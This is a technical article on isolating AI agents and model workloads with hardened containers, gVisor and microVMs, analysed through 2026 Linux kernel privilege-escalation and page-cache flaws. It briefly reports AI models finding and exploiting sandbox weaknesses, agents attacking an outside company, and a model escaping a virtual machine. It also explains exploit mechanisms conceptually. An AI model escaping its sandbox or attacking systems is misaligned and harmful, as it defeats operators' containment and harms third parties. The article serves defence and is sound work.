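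XBOW, which makes automated security-testing software, used an AI system to find the flaw. According to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, human reviewers had considered it too weak to matter, but XBOW's system used a 16-byte write to gain root access. Kernel developers fixed the flaw in July.

An attacker needs system-wide CAP_NET_ADMIN to use the flaw, so creating a user namespace doesn't help. Docker doesn't grant this capability by default, so a container with default settings was safe even on an unpatched kernel. A privileged container was vulnerable on such a kernel, and so was one to which the operator had added CAP_NET_ADMIN without giving it its own user namespace. Seven of the eight security-testing agents that Pasquini and colleagues examined request this capability.

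Even in a container with its own network, CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a process reach kernel code that processes without the capability can't, and a bug in that code can affect the whole host.

The kernel can also check for the right capability in the wrong namespace. BellSoft's *CVE-2026-72053* (2026) describes a flaw in the code for network tunnels. A tunnel can belong to one network namespace while its device is in another. The kernel checked for CAP_NET_ADMIN only in the device's namespace, so a process with that capability there could change a tunnel in a namespace where it lacked the capability. The corrected kernel checks both namespaces. BellSoft gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, although its description mentions only changes to tunnels, not control of the host.

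### When a user namespace is enough

Fragnesia and CVE-2026-46331 also require CAP_NET_ADMIN, but an attacker can get it in a new user namespace. On many distributions any local user can create one, so the requirement stops almost no one outside a container.

Fragnesia is one of a group of flaws called Dirty Frag. Most of them are in the code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and the first became public on 7 May 2026, according to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026). William Bowling of the security company Zellic found Fragnesia with the help of an AI auditing tool, as Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* reports. It lets an attacker change the page cache's copy of any file they can read. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* says the public demonstration altered the cached copy of su so that running it gave the attacker root. A reboot or a cache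 flush restored the original.

CVE-2026-46331 has a similar effect through traffic control, the part of the kernel that schedules and modifies network packets. Before editing a packet, the kernel should make a private copy of the data it will change. Antipov (2026), in *На диске всё чисто, а root уже взяли*, explains that the kernel checked the permitted range before working out the edit's final position, so the edit could fall outside the private copy and change a cached file.

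Antipov reports that that fix appeared on a public mailing list in late May, described as an ordinary correction of data corruption. The flaw received its CVE number on 16 June, and a working exploit was public within a day. Administrators who waited for the security announcement had almost no time to update and had to rely on whatever limits were already in place.

An empty bounding set doesn't stop either attack, so the operator has to prevent the creation of user namespaces. Red Hat recommends setting `user.max_user_namespaces` to 0 where IPsec has to keep working, and warns that this may affect rootless containers, sandboxed browsers and Flatpak. For CVE-2026-46331, UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* recommends disabling user namespaces or preventing the kernel from loading the vulnerable module, act_pedit. Blocking the module is less disruptive on a server that doesn't use it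 to edit packets, but it doesn't protect against later flaws of the same type.

Docker's default seccomp filter prevents an ordinary container from creating the namespace. Kubernetes' Restricted standard requires a seccomp filter, and the usual runtime filters block this too. A Baseline pod may have no filter. Its processes could then reach both flaws on a node that lets ordinary users create namespaces, unless a security module stopped them. The Restricted standard's seccomp requirement was therefore more useful here than its requirement to drop all capabilities.

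The author of the exploit for CVE-2026-46331 tried it on several distributions, and the results bear on the dispute over Ubuntu's namespace restriction:

| System | Result with default settings |
|---|---|
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | The exploit gained root |
| Debian 13 | The exploit gained root |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | The exploit worked through AppArmor profiles that still permit user namespaces |
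| Ubuntu 26.04 | AppArmor blocked the exploit, although the kernel was vulnerable |

Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* confirms the last result. Programs could still get around the restriction in Ubuntu 24.04, as Qualys had found. By Ubuntu 26.04, the restriction protected an unpatched kernel from a real exploit, which supports Canonical's case for keeping it.

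### How far a security module helps

Red Hat tried to use Fragnesia from inside three kinds of pod on OpenShift, all on a node with a vulnerable kernel. The author, Sean Rickerd, published the results in Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends when page cache vulnerabilities keep coming back*:

| Pod | How far the exploit got |
|---|---|
| OpenShift's default restrictions | It couldn't create a user namespace |
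| Root, with a constraint that allows any user ID | SELinux refused the namespace operations it needed |
| Root and privileged, with no seccomp filter | It created a namespace, but SELinux didn't let it write the table of user IDs |

The first two results are useful to operators because they show that an old application that has to run as root doesn't automatically expose the node to this kind of flaw. The third is weaker evidence. A privileged pod already holds CAP_NET_ADMIN in the host's user namespace and doesn't need a new namespace to get it, so an exploit adapted to such a pod might not depend on the step that SELinux blocked. Rickerd is a technical marketing manager, and he tested a single exploit on his employer's product.

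Red Hat's own instructions to customers are more cautious. Its support article on Dirty Frag and Fragnesia offers a BPF program that blocks the vulnerable kernel functions on every node. For Fragnesia, the program blocks them only in unprivileged pods, so that OpenShift's own IPsec keeps working. Red Hat calls privileged pods, and pods that share the host's namespaces, "a viable attack surface" and recommends updating as soon as possible.

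SELinux can keep a process away from a vulnerable part of the kernel, but it can't restrain an attacker who can already rewrite the kernel's memory, as a flaw disclosed about six weeks later shows. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) covers CVE-2026-53362, a missing bounds check in the code that splits large network packets. To reach it, an attacker must be able to create a network namespace, which ordinary users can do on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 by creating a user namespace first. The resulting error can give the attacker control over kernel memory. The attacker can then overwrite the record of a process's user IDs and capabilities, bypass SELinux and leave the container.

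### Copy Fail

Theori, a security company, disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April 2026. Its researcher Taeyang Lee had found the flaw with help from the company's AI tool for analysing source code. According to *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, a note from the CERT/CC coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, an unprivileged local user could write four bytes of their choice into the page cache's copy of any file they could read. The attack didn't depend on lucky timing, and an attacker could repeat it to change more of the file. Theori published a 732-byte demonstration program that altered a setuid program to gain root.

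The bug was in AF_ALG, an interface that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains that developers sped up some encryption operations in 2017 by using the same memory for input and output. When the input came from a file, that memory could include the file's pages in the page cache. Most algorithms only read those pages, but one used the output area for temporary values and wrote four bytes into the cached pages. The kernel did not check that the memory was set aside for such writes. The fix restores separate memory for input and output.

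A normal write to a cached file also marks the page as changed, so that the kernel later saves it to disk. Copy Fail didn't set that mark, so the change never reached the disk, where a file-integrity check might have found it.

The first affected version was Linux 4.14, according to the kernel developers' CVE record, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* (2026). The University of Toronto also gives 4.14. CERT/CC gives 4.17 but dates that version to 2017, which fits 4.14, since 4.17 didn't appear until 2018.

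The Linux security team learned of Lee's discovery on 23 March, and developers committed the main fix on 1 April, four weeks before the public disclosure. But most servers run older kernels that need their own version of each fix. On the day of disclosure, *CVE-2026-31431* (Schaumann, 2026) quoted a kernel announcement that listed fixes only for versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. CIRCL's copy of the CVE record now lists five more, the oldest for the 5.10 series, and marks the flaw as actively exploited. By 30 April, the University of Toronto was already warning of reported attacks.

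### What blocking setuid execution would have achieved

Copy Fail needed no capabilities beyond those a default container has, according to Docker (2026). The attacker only had to open an AF_ALG socket, which Docker's default profiles allowed. An empty bounding set, no_new_privs and a separate user namespace don't block that socket, so they don't stop the write to the page cache.

The no_new_privs flag closes the most direct route to root. An attacker who has changed the cached copy of su still has to make the altered code run as root, and executing su doesn't do that when the flag is on. Removing every setuid program from the image would close the same route.

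The alteration remains, however, and other containers may use the same file. Suppose an operator runs twenty tool sandboxes on one host, all from the same image. They normally share the image's files, and therefore the cached copies, to save memory and disk space. If a job in one sandbox alters a program, the other nineteen may run the altered version with access to their own users' data. If another container runs the altered file as root, the attacker's code gets root there. Turning on no_new_privs in that container doesn't prevent this, because its process was already root before it ran the program.

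Setuid programs are the most convenient target, but an attacker can also change a library or configuration file that a more privileged process later uses. File permissions and read-only mounts don't prevent the change, because the attacker only needs to be able to read the file. The attacker can therefore also change files in any host directory that an operator shares with a container as read-only, a setting that people usually regard as safe.

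Whether an attacker could use Copy Fail to reach the host therefore depended on what the host and the container shared. The University of Toronto calls it a container escape, while CERT/CC says only that attackers may use it for one. Rickerd tested it on OpenShift before he turned to Fragnesia. He became root inside a pod almost immediately but couldn't reach the host. His result doesn't contradict Docker's warning, which also covers other containers on the same machine. A service that runs different customers' code from one image has to worry about attacks on those containers at least as much as attacks on the host.

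### The repairs and temporary measures

CERT/CC recommends updating the kernel. Administrators who can't update immediately can prevent the kernel from loading algif_aead, the module that contains the flaw. If the module is built into the kernel, they can disable it with a boot option and restart the machine. CERT/CC warns that either measure may affect applications that use the kernel's encryption interface.

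For containers, it lists three further ways to deny access to AF_ALG:

- a seccomp filter that refuses to create AF_ALG sockets
- an AppArmor rule that does the same
- a BPF program on the host that refuses them for every container.

The note also says that an attacker can't use the flaw directly to get from a virtual machine to its host.

Docker tried the seccomp filter first. Version 29.4.2 blocked requests for an AF_ALG socket, but x86 Linux has an older system call that can also create sockets. Programs pass the socket type to that call in a block of memory, which a seccomp filter can't read. Docker therefore blocked the older call completely, assuming that few programs still used it. That cut off networking for many 32-bit programs, including those written in Go and some games.

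Version 29.4.3 allowed the older call again and moved the main restriction to AppArmor and SELinux. These modules check the request when the kernel creates the socket, so it doesn't matter which system call the program used. Docker kept the seccomp rule as a second barrier against the ordinary call.

Docker's announcement says a host is safe if it has either a patched kernel or Docker 29.4.3, but Docker's later explanation contradicts this. On a host without a security module, a process can still reach AF_ALG through the older call, even from a 64-bit container. On a host that uses SELinux, the operator also has to load Docker's new policy and run the daemon with SELinux support enabled. The update is enough only where one of the security modules actually applies to the container.

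Even so, the container software gave some administrators their only quick defence. When Docker published its account on 27 May, almost a month after the disclosure, Ubuntu still had no patched kernel. AF_ALG was also easy to do without, since few programs in containers use it. An inference server or a sandbox for Python scripts would rarely need it, and a filter written for such a workload could have blocked it before anyone knew of the flaw.

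### Results across many flaws

In 2018 Lin and colleagues presented *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* at the security conference ACSAC. They collected 223 exploits that could work on container platforms, chose 88 as typical and ran them inside containers with default settings. Fifty of the 88, or about 57%, succeeded.

That figure includes attacks that never left the container. The researchers looked more closely at privilege escalation, since an attacker who gains full privilege can turn off the container's protections. Eleven of the privilege escalation exploits still broke out of the container. Capabilities, seccomp and security modules did more to prevent privilege escalation than namespaces and control groups did. The researchers also found that these mechanisms depend on one another, so a weakness in one can undermine the rest. In CVE-2022-0492, a later example, the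 limit on CAP_SYS_ADMIN held only if the seccomp filter or a security module was also in place.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its percentages are a poor guide to how likely an attack on a container is to succeed today, because Docker's default profiles and the kernel have changed a great deal since 2018, and because the sample consists of published exploits, which attackers don't use equally often.

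Cybernews quotes a much stronger recent claim from Depthfirst, a company that sells AI-based security tools: "Containers are no longer a security boundary". Depthfirst counts 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That number is a poor measure of danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any fixed bug that might affect security, and many of those bugs can't be used to escape from a container. The company's complaint about slow updates is better supported. It said that CVE-2026-80521, a container escape it had disclosed in August, was still unpatched in the latest release of Ubuntu. Updates for Copy Fail were also slow.

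AI tools helped find Copy Fail, Fragnesia and CVE-2026-72018. Rickerd counted four major privilege-escalation flaws in about two weeks, all of which let an attacker change files in the page cache. Once one such mistake is public, researchers can search neighbouring code for others, and automated tools make that search easier. Operators benefit more from a setting that keeps containers away from a whole part of the kernel than from a measure against a single flaw.

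Many containers don't have these settings. In *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests* (2023), Rahman and colleagues examined 2,039 files that describe Kubernetes workloads, from 92 open-source repositories, and found 1,051 security misconfigurations. One category was a missing security context, which leaves the permissive defaults in place. The total also includes unrelated omissions, such as missing resource limits. Published example files may also be less strict than the ones companies use.

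Careless settings matter more when the process inside the container can look for them. SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 test of AI models in deliberately weakened containers, found that frontier models could identify and use known weaknesses, including excess privileges. Limits on setuid and Linux capabilities also don't determine which outside services a process can contact. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over the network.

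## When does a model-running process need its own kernel?

A container normally sends its system calls straight to the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw such as Copy Fail can affect the whole machine even if the operator has dropped every capability. An operator can avoid this by giving the workload its own kernel. gVisor, an open-source project from Google, uses an ordinary program that imitates the Linux kernel, while a microVM runs a real Linux kernel in a small virtual machine. In either case, an attacker who becomes root in the sandbox gains much less power over the host, but can still use any network access, shared files and credentials the operator has given the sandbox.

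### gVisor

Adam the Automator, a tutorial site, explains that system calls from a gVisor container go to a component called the Sentry instead of the host's kernel. A typical call goes like this:

1. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out.
2. The Sentry checks the caller's user ID and capabilities, which it keeps in its own records.
3. If the operation concerns only the sandbox, such as changing a process's user ID, the Sentry completes it in its own memory.
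4. If the operation needs something from the host, such as data from a disk, the Sentry or a helper program asks the host's kernel for it. A seccomp filter restricts what the Sentry can ask for.

When someone in the sandbox runs a setuid-root program, the Sentry records the process as user 0. The process's user ID on the host doesn't change, and the host's kernel grants it no additional privileges.

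In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, published on gVisor's own blog, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three AI agents in separate gVisor sandboxes. One agent ran as root, which they say isn't a security risk because root in gVisor doesn't have root access to the host. They also ran a Docker daemon inside gVisor with `--cap-add=all`. That option would be alarming in an ordinary container, but here the capabilities apply only inside the sandbox. For example, a program there that prints the kernel's log gets gVisor's log, not the host's.

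Their article is a set-up guide, so it shows that these programs work under gVisor but doesn't test gVisor against an attacker. They needed an agent in one sandbox to control the Docker daemon in another, so they turned on an option that lets sandboxed programs use local sockets in directories shared with the host. This convenience can weaken the sandbox. If an operator with the same option also shared the host's Docker socket, sandboxed programs could control the host's daemon.

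Perot and Chen also built a container image from untrusted source code. They ran the build in a disposable gVisor sandbox, then loaded the finished image into the host's Docker daemon. The build was well contained, but the host's daemon had to unpack the image outside the sandbox.

### MicroVMs and Kata Containers

In a virtual machine, the processor's virtualization features separate the guest from the host. The guest's kernel handles system calls from the guest's programs. When the guest needs a disk or network connection, a program on the host called a virtual machine monitor provides a virtual one. Firecracker is a monitor from Amazon Web Services that leaves out most of the devices an ordinary virtual machine has.

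Kata Containers lets operators use virtual machines through normal container tools. In Kubernetes, they select it by naming a runtime class in the pod's specification, without changing the container images. Each pod gets one virtual machine, so all the containers in the pod share a guest kernel.

Root in a microVM can control the whole guest, including its kernel. According to Rutgers University, even a kernel compromise stays within the virtual machine. For example, a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN can mount the guest's disks, but it can mount the host's disks only if the operator has attached them to the guest.

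The table compares what root can do with every capability, assuming that no filter or security module interferes and that the ordinary container has no user namespace of its own:

| Operation | Ordinary container | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load a kernel module | Adds code to the host's kernel | Fails, because the Sentry doesn't support modules | Adds code to the guest's kernel |
| Mount a filesystem | The host's kernel mounts it | The Sentry mounts it in the sandbox | The guest's kernel mounts it |
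| Read the kernel's log | Shows the host's log | Shows the Sentry's log | Shows the guest's log |
| Write to a shared host directory | Changes the host's files | Changes the host's files | Changes the host's files |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because a separate kernel doesn't stop root in the sandbox from placing a setuid-root program in a writable shared directory. Privileged mode also needs care with Kata, because the container runtime may pass the host's devices into the guest. The containerd setting `privileged_without_host_devices` prevents this.

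### Two attacks on three pods

In July 2026, Red Hat tested how much a separate kernel adds to the limits inside a container. It ran the same coding agent in three pods, one using Kata Containers, one using NVIDIA's OpenShell, and one running OpenShell inside a Kata microVM. On its own, OpenShell adds no_new_privs, a network proxy and other limits, but the agent still shares the host's kernel.

One attack read the agent's environment variables, which often contain secret keys, and sent them to another pod. The other used Copy Fail to alter a harmless text file in the page cache. Red Hat then started a new container from the same image on the same machine and read the file there to see whether the change had spread.

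| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets over the network | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Alter a file through Copy Fail | Blocked | Succeeded, and the change appeared in the new container | Blocked |

Red Hat ran the commands itself instead of tricking the model into running them. The first attack therefore tests the network limits and doesn't measure how often a model would follow an attacker's instructions. Kata didn't stop the attack because sending a web request is a normal operation for a virtual machine.

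Red Hat labels the successful Copy Fail attack "host compromised", but in the test it only changed a file that another container could read. Red Hat didn't use it to take control of the host. Red Hat also argues that OpenShell couldn't have blocked the kernel's encryption interface without breaking other software, but Docker blocks that interface by default, which suggests otherwise. A shared-kernel sandbox with the same restriction could have stopped the attack, but somebody had to know which interface to block, whereas the microVM protected the other containers without anyone needing to know this.

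The attack failed even inside the microVM because Kata's shared filesystem didn't give it a suitable page to change, so the test doesn't show what happens after an attacker takes over a guest's kernel. Kata is designed to keep the damage inside the guest, and Red Hat expects that it would.

### What stronger isolation costs

Red Hat called its results benchmark data, but they cover only whether the attacks succeeded, not speed or memory. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* gives the Firecracker project's own figures for a microVM:

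- It can start in less than 125 milliseconds.
- It needs less than 5 MiB of extra memory.
- One host can create up to 150 of them per second.

At those rates, a host could start 1,000 microVMs in about seven seconds, with about 5 GB of overhead. Total memory use would be much higher in practice, because the 5 MiB doesn't include the memory that each guest's kernel and programs use. The startup time of an eighth of a second matters little for a job that compiles a program, but it adds up if an agent starts a new microVM for every short command, so it often makes sense to keep one for the whole job.

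MicroVMs also lose some of the memory savings that containers get from sharing one cached copy of an image's files. Twenty microVMs with separate page caches may each keep their own copy. This uses more memory but prevents Copy Fail from changing a file for all of them at once.

gVisor has a different pattern of costs. A program's calculations run directly on the processor, so they should be about as fast as usual, but each system call takes longer because the Sentry has to handle it. Installing packages or searching thousands of small files will suffer more than a long calculation. An operator should therefore time the agent's real jobs, since a test that only multiplies matrices would make gVisor look almost free.

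gVisor can also cause compatibility problems, because the Sentry has to imitate everything a program expects from Linux. Perot and Chen had to give the containers in one application fixed network addresses, because their usual way of finding one another by name didn't work with gVisor's network software. A microVM avoids most such problems by running real Linux. But it needs the processor's virtualization features, which gVisor can run without and which cloud providers don't offer on every rented virtual machine.

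### Passing a GPU through

A GPU weakens either kind of isolation, because the sandbox needs a path to real hardware. gVisor's nvproxy component passes the application's requests to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel. Adam the Automator notes that this still exposes parts of that kernel, and that gVisor supports only selected driver versions and commands. If a permitted request triggers a driver bug, it does so in the host's kernel, as it would from an ordinary container.

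The operator can permit fewer requests. Perot and Chen's configuration allowed every category of driver function, including graphics and video, but an inference server usually needs only the compute functions. They also installed the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and gVisor doesn't confine any part of it that runs on the host.

Operators usually give a microVM the whole GPU. The guest runs NVIDIA's driver in its own kernel, so a bug in the driver affects the guest first. However, the GPU can read and write the computer's memory directly, so the host relies on a hardware component called an IOMMU to confine it to the guest's memory. The GPU also has its own memory and firmware, which the operator must reset or check before giving the GPU to another customer. Firecracker has traditionally left out GPU support to keep its list of devices short, so operators who need a GPU usually use Kata with a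 larger virtual machine monitor.

Most agents can avoid the problem because their commands don't need a GPU. The model needs one, but it can run elsewhere and receive requests over the network. Perot and Chen gave their GPUs only to the inference server and ran the agents in other sandboxes. An agent that writes and tests GPU code or trains models, however, needs a GPU where its code runs.

### Limits inside the virtual machine

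The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the NCSC's scale for compute isolation, which ranges from running the agent alongside other workloads without isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, but warns that they might find and exploit weaknesses in it. It therefore encourages organisations to use several layers of isolation and check their configuration regularly.

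*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, describes how the company runs the software around each agent in a dedicated virtual machine, never on a shared host or an employee's computer. Inside that machine, containers and system-call filters separate the agent's work from everything else. If an agent damages the virtual machine, an operator can inspect the machine and restore it to an earlier state.

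Privilege limits inside a virtual machine still matter because the virtual machine protects the host, but not guest processes from each other. Suppose a microVM runs an agent's commands alongside a supervisor that records them and filters their network traffic, and also holds a token for a code repository. If the commands run as root with every capability, they can read the supervisor's memory, change the guest's firewall and copy the token without escaping the virtual machine.

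If the commands instead run under their own non-root user ID, with an empty bounding set and no_new_privs, the guest's kernel blocks all three operations, provided a different user owns the supervisor's files and the token. The guest must also stop the commands from creating user namespaces. The same limits protect other workloads in the guest, such as another container in the same Kata pod. Giving an agent root, as Docker Sandboxes does, is more reasonable when the guest holds nothing that needs protection from the agent.

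These limits depend on the guest's kernel. Red Hat warns that an attacker who can corrupt a kernel may also be able to corrupt a supervisor that runs on it. Red Hat's third pod has this weakness because OpenShell's proxy runs inside the microVM. If an attacker disabled the proxy through a flaw in the guest's kernel, the host would remain safe, but Kata wouldn't stop the secrets from leaving over the network. Filtering the traffic outside the microVM avoids this.

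The NCSC's suggestion to use a proxy to add credentials to an agent's requests is useful for the same reason. The keys are never in the guest, so the agent can't copy them, although it can still misuse any request that the proxy permits. The NCSC also recommends separating the agent's execution from inference and supporting services.

Operators also need a way to stop an agent from outside. The NCSC says that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that operators should be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. It covers tests of AI used in cyber security, but the advice applies equally well to agents in production.

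### Patching and exposed devices

Unmitigated Risk's *The Rise of the Accidental Insider and the AI Attacker* ranks virtual machines above containers because a virtual machine exposes only "a handful of hypervisor calls" instead of a whole kernel. That is broadly right, but it omits virtual devices. The host runs code to process the guest's requests to each device, and a bug in that code may let an attacker escape. In August 2026, the security company Trail of Bits reported that a cyber-capable AI model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine.

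Shared directories, graphics, USB devices and GPUs all add code that an attacker can reach, so an operator should remove every device that the workload doesn't use. A sandbox for Python scripts may need only a disk, plus a network connection if it works online. Firecracker leaves out many such devices by design, whereas a general-purpose virtual machine monitor may leave the choice to the operator.

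A separate kernel also gives the operator more software to update:

| Component | gVisor | MicroVM |
|---|---|---|
| Host's kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Software that provides the sandbox | gVisor | The virtual machine monitor and Kata, if used |
| Guest's kernel | None | Yes |
| GPU driver, if used | On the host | In the guest |

Kata's guest kernel is separate from the host's, so updating the host doesn't update it. A running microVM also keeps its old kernel until someone restarts the VM. Even with an unpatched guest kernel, the microVM may protect the host from a flaw like Copy Fail, but the supervisor and neighbours inside the guest remain exposed.

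### Choosing a level of isolation

Red Hat, which sells a version of Kata Containers, says a well-patched, tightly configured container with network policies might be enough for a traditional web application, but considers coding agents riskier. Some advocates of virtual machines would use them almost everywhere. Superuser, a publication of the foundation that hosts Kata, quotes a panellist who wants to sandbox every workload that an operator doesn't trust completely, and who adds that nobody ever has complete trust. Red Hat's distinction is more useful because it depends on what the workload does, whereas the panellist's rule, taken literally, covers every program.

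Ranking whole products by strength can mislead, because a sandbox can be strong in one part and weak in another. Red Hat's Kata-only pod, for example, had strong compute isolation but no network filter. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, discusses a scale that gives seven parts of a sandbox, including compute isolation, network access and credentials, separate strength scores from 0 to 4. Namespaces and seccomp filters score 3 because a process can't undo them, while 4 is for structural separation.

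The table below applies to compute isolation. Every row also needs suitable limits on the network and credentials:

| Code | Tenants | GPU in the sandbox? | Consequence of failure | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed inference server or training job | One | Yes | Affects one team's services | Hardened container |
| An agent's unreviewed code | One | No | Loses a disposable machine without secrets | Hardened container |
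| An agent's unreviewed code | One | No | Exposes other services or credentials | gVisor or a microVM |
| An agent's unreviewed code | One | Yes | Exposes other services or credentials | gVisor if it supports the driver, or a virtual machine with its own GPU |
| Customers' or agents' unreviewed code | Several | No | Exposes one customer's data to another | A separate microVM for each customer |
| Customers' or agents' unreviewed code | Several | Yes | Exposes one customer's data to another | A virtual machine whose GPU serves one customer at a time |
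| Security tests by a highly capable model | Any | Either | Could harm outside systems | Dedicated hardware with no external network |

The fourth row is the hardest to settle. gVisor is easier to fit into an existing container service, but it leaves the host's GPU driver exposed. A virtual machine is the better choice if a compromise of the host would be serious and the operator can spare a whole GPU.

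A hardened container here means one that meets Kubernetes' Restricted standard, has no writable host directories and runs on a promptly patched kernel. It is a reasonable choice for an inference server that runs reviewed code for one organisation, even if many people send it requests, because those people don't choose what code it runs. That changes if customers can upload their own container images, or models in formats that can contain code.

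A container that shares the host's kernel can also be reasonable for an agent if the whole host is disposable. Many operators rent virtual machines from a cloud provider, and if each tenant has a separate one, the tenants don't share a kernel. An escape from a container then reaches only that tenant's other work. If the machine runs a single job and holds no lasting credentials, a microVM inside it would add little protection, because the operator could delete almost everything an escape would reach.
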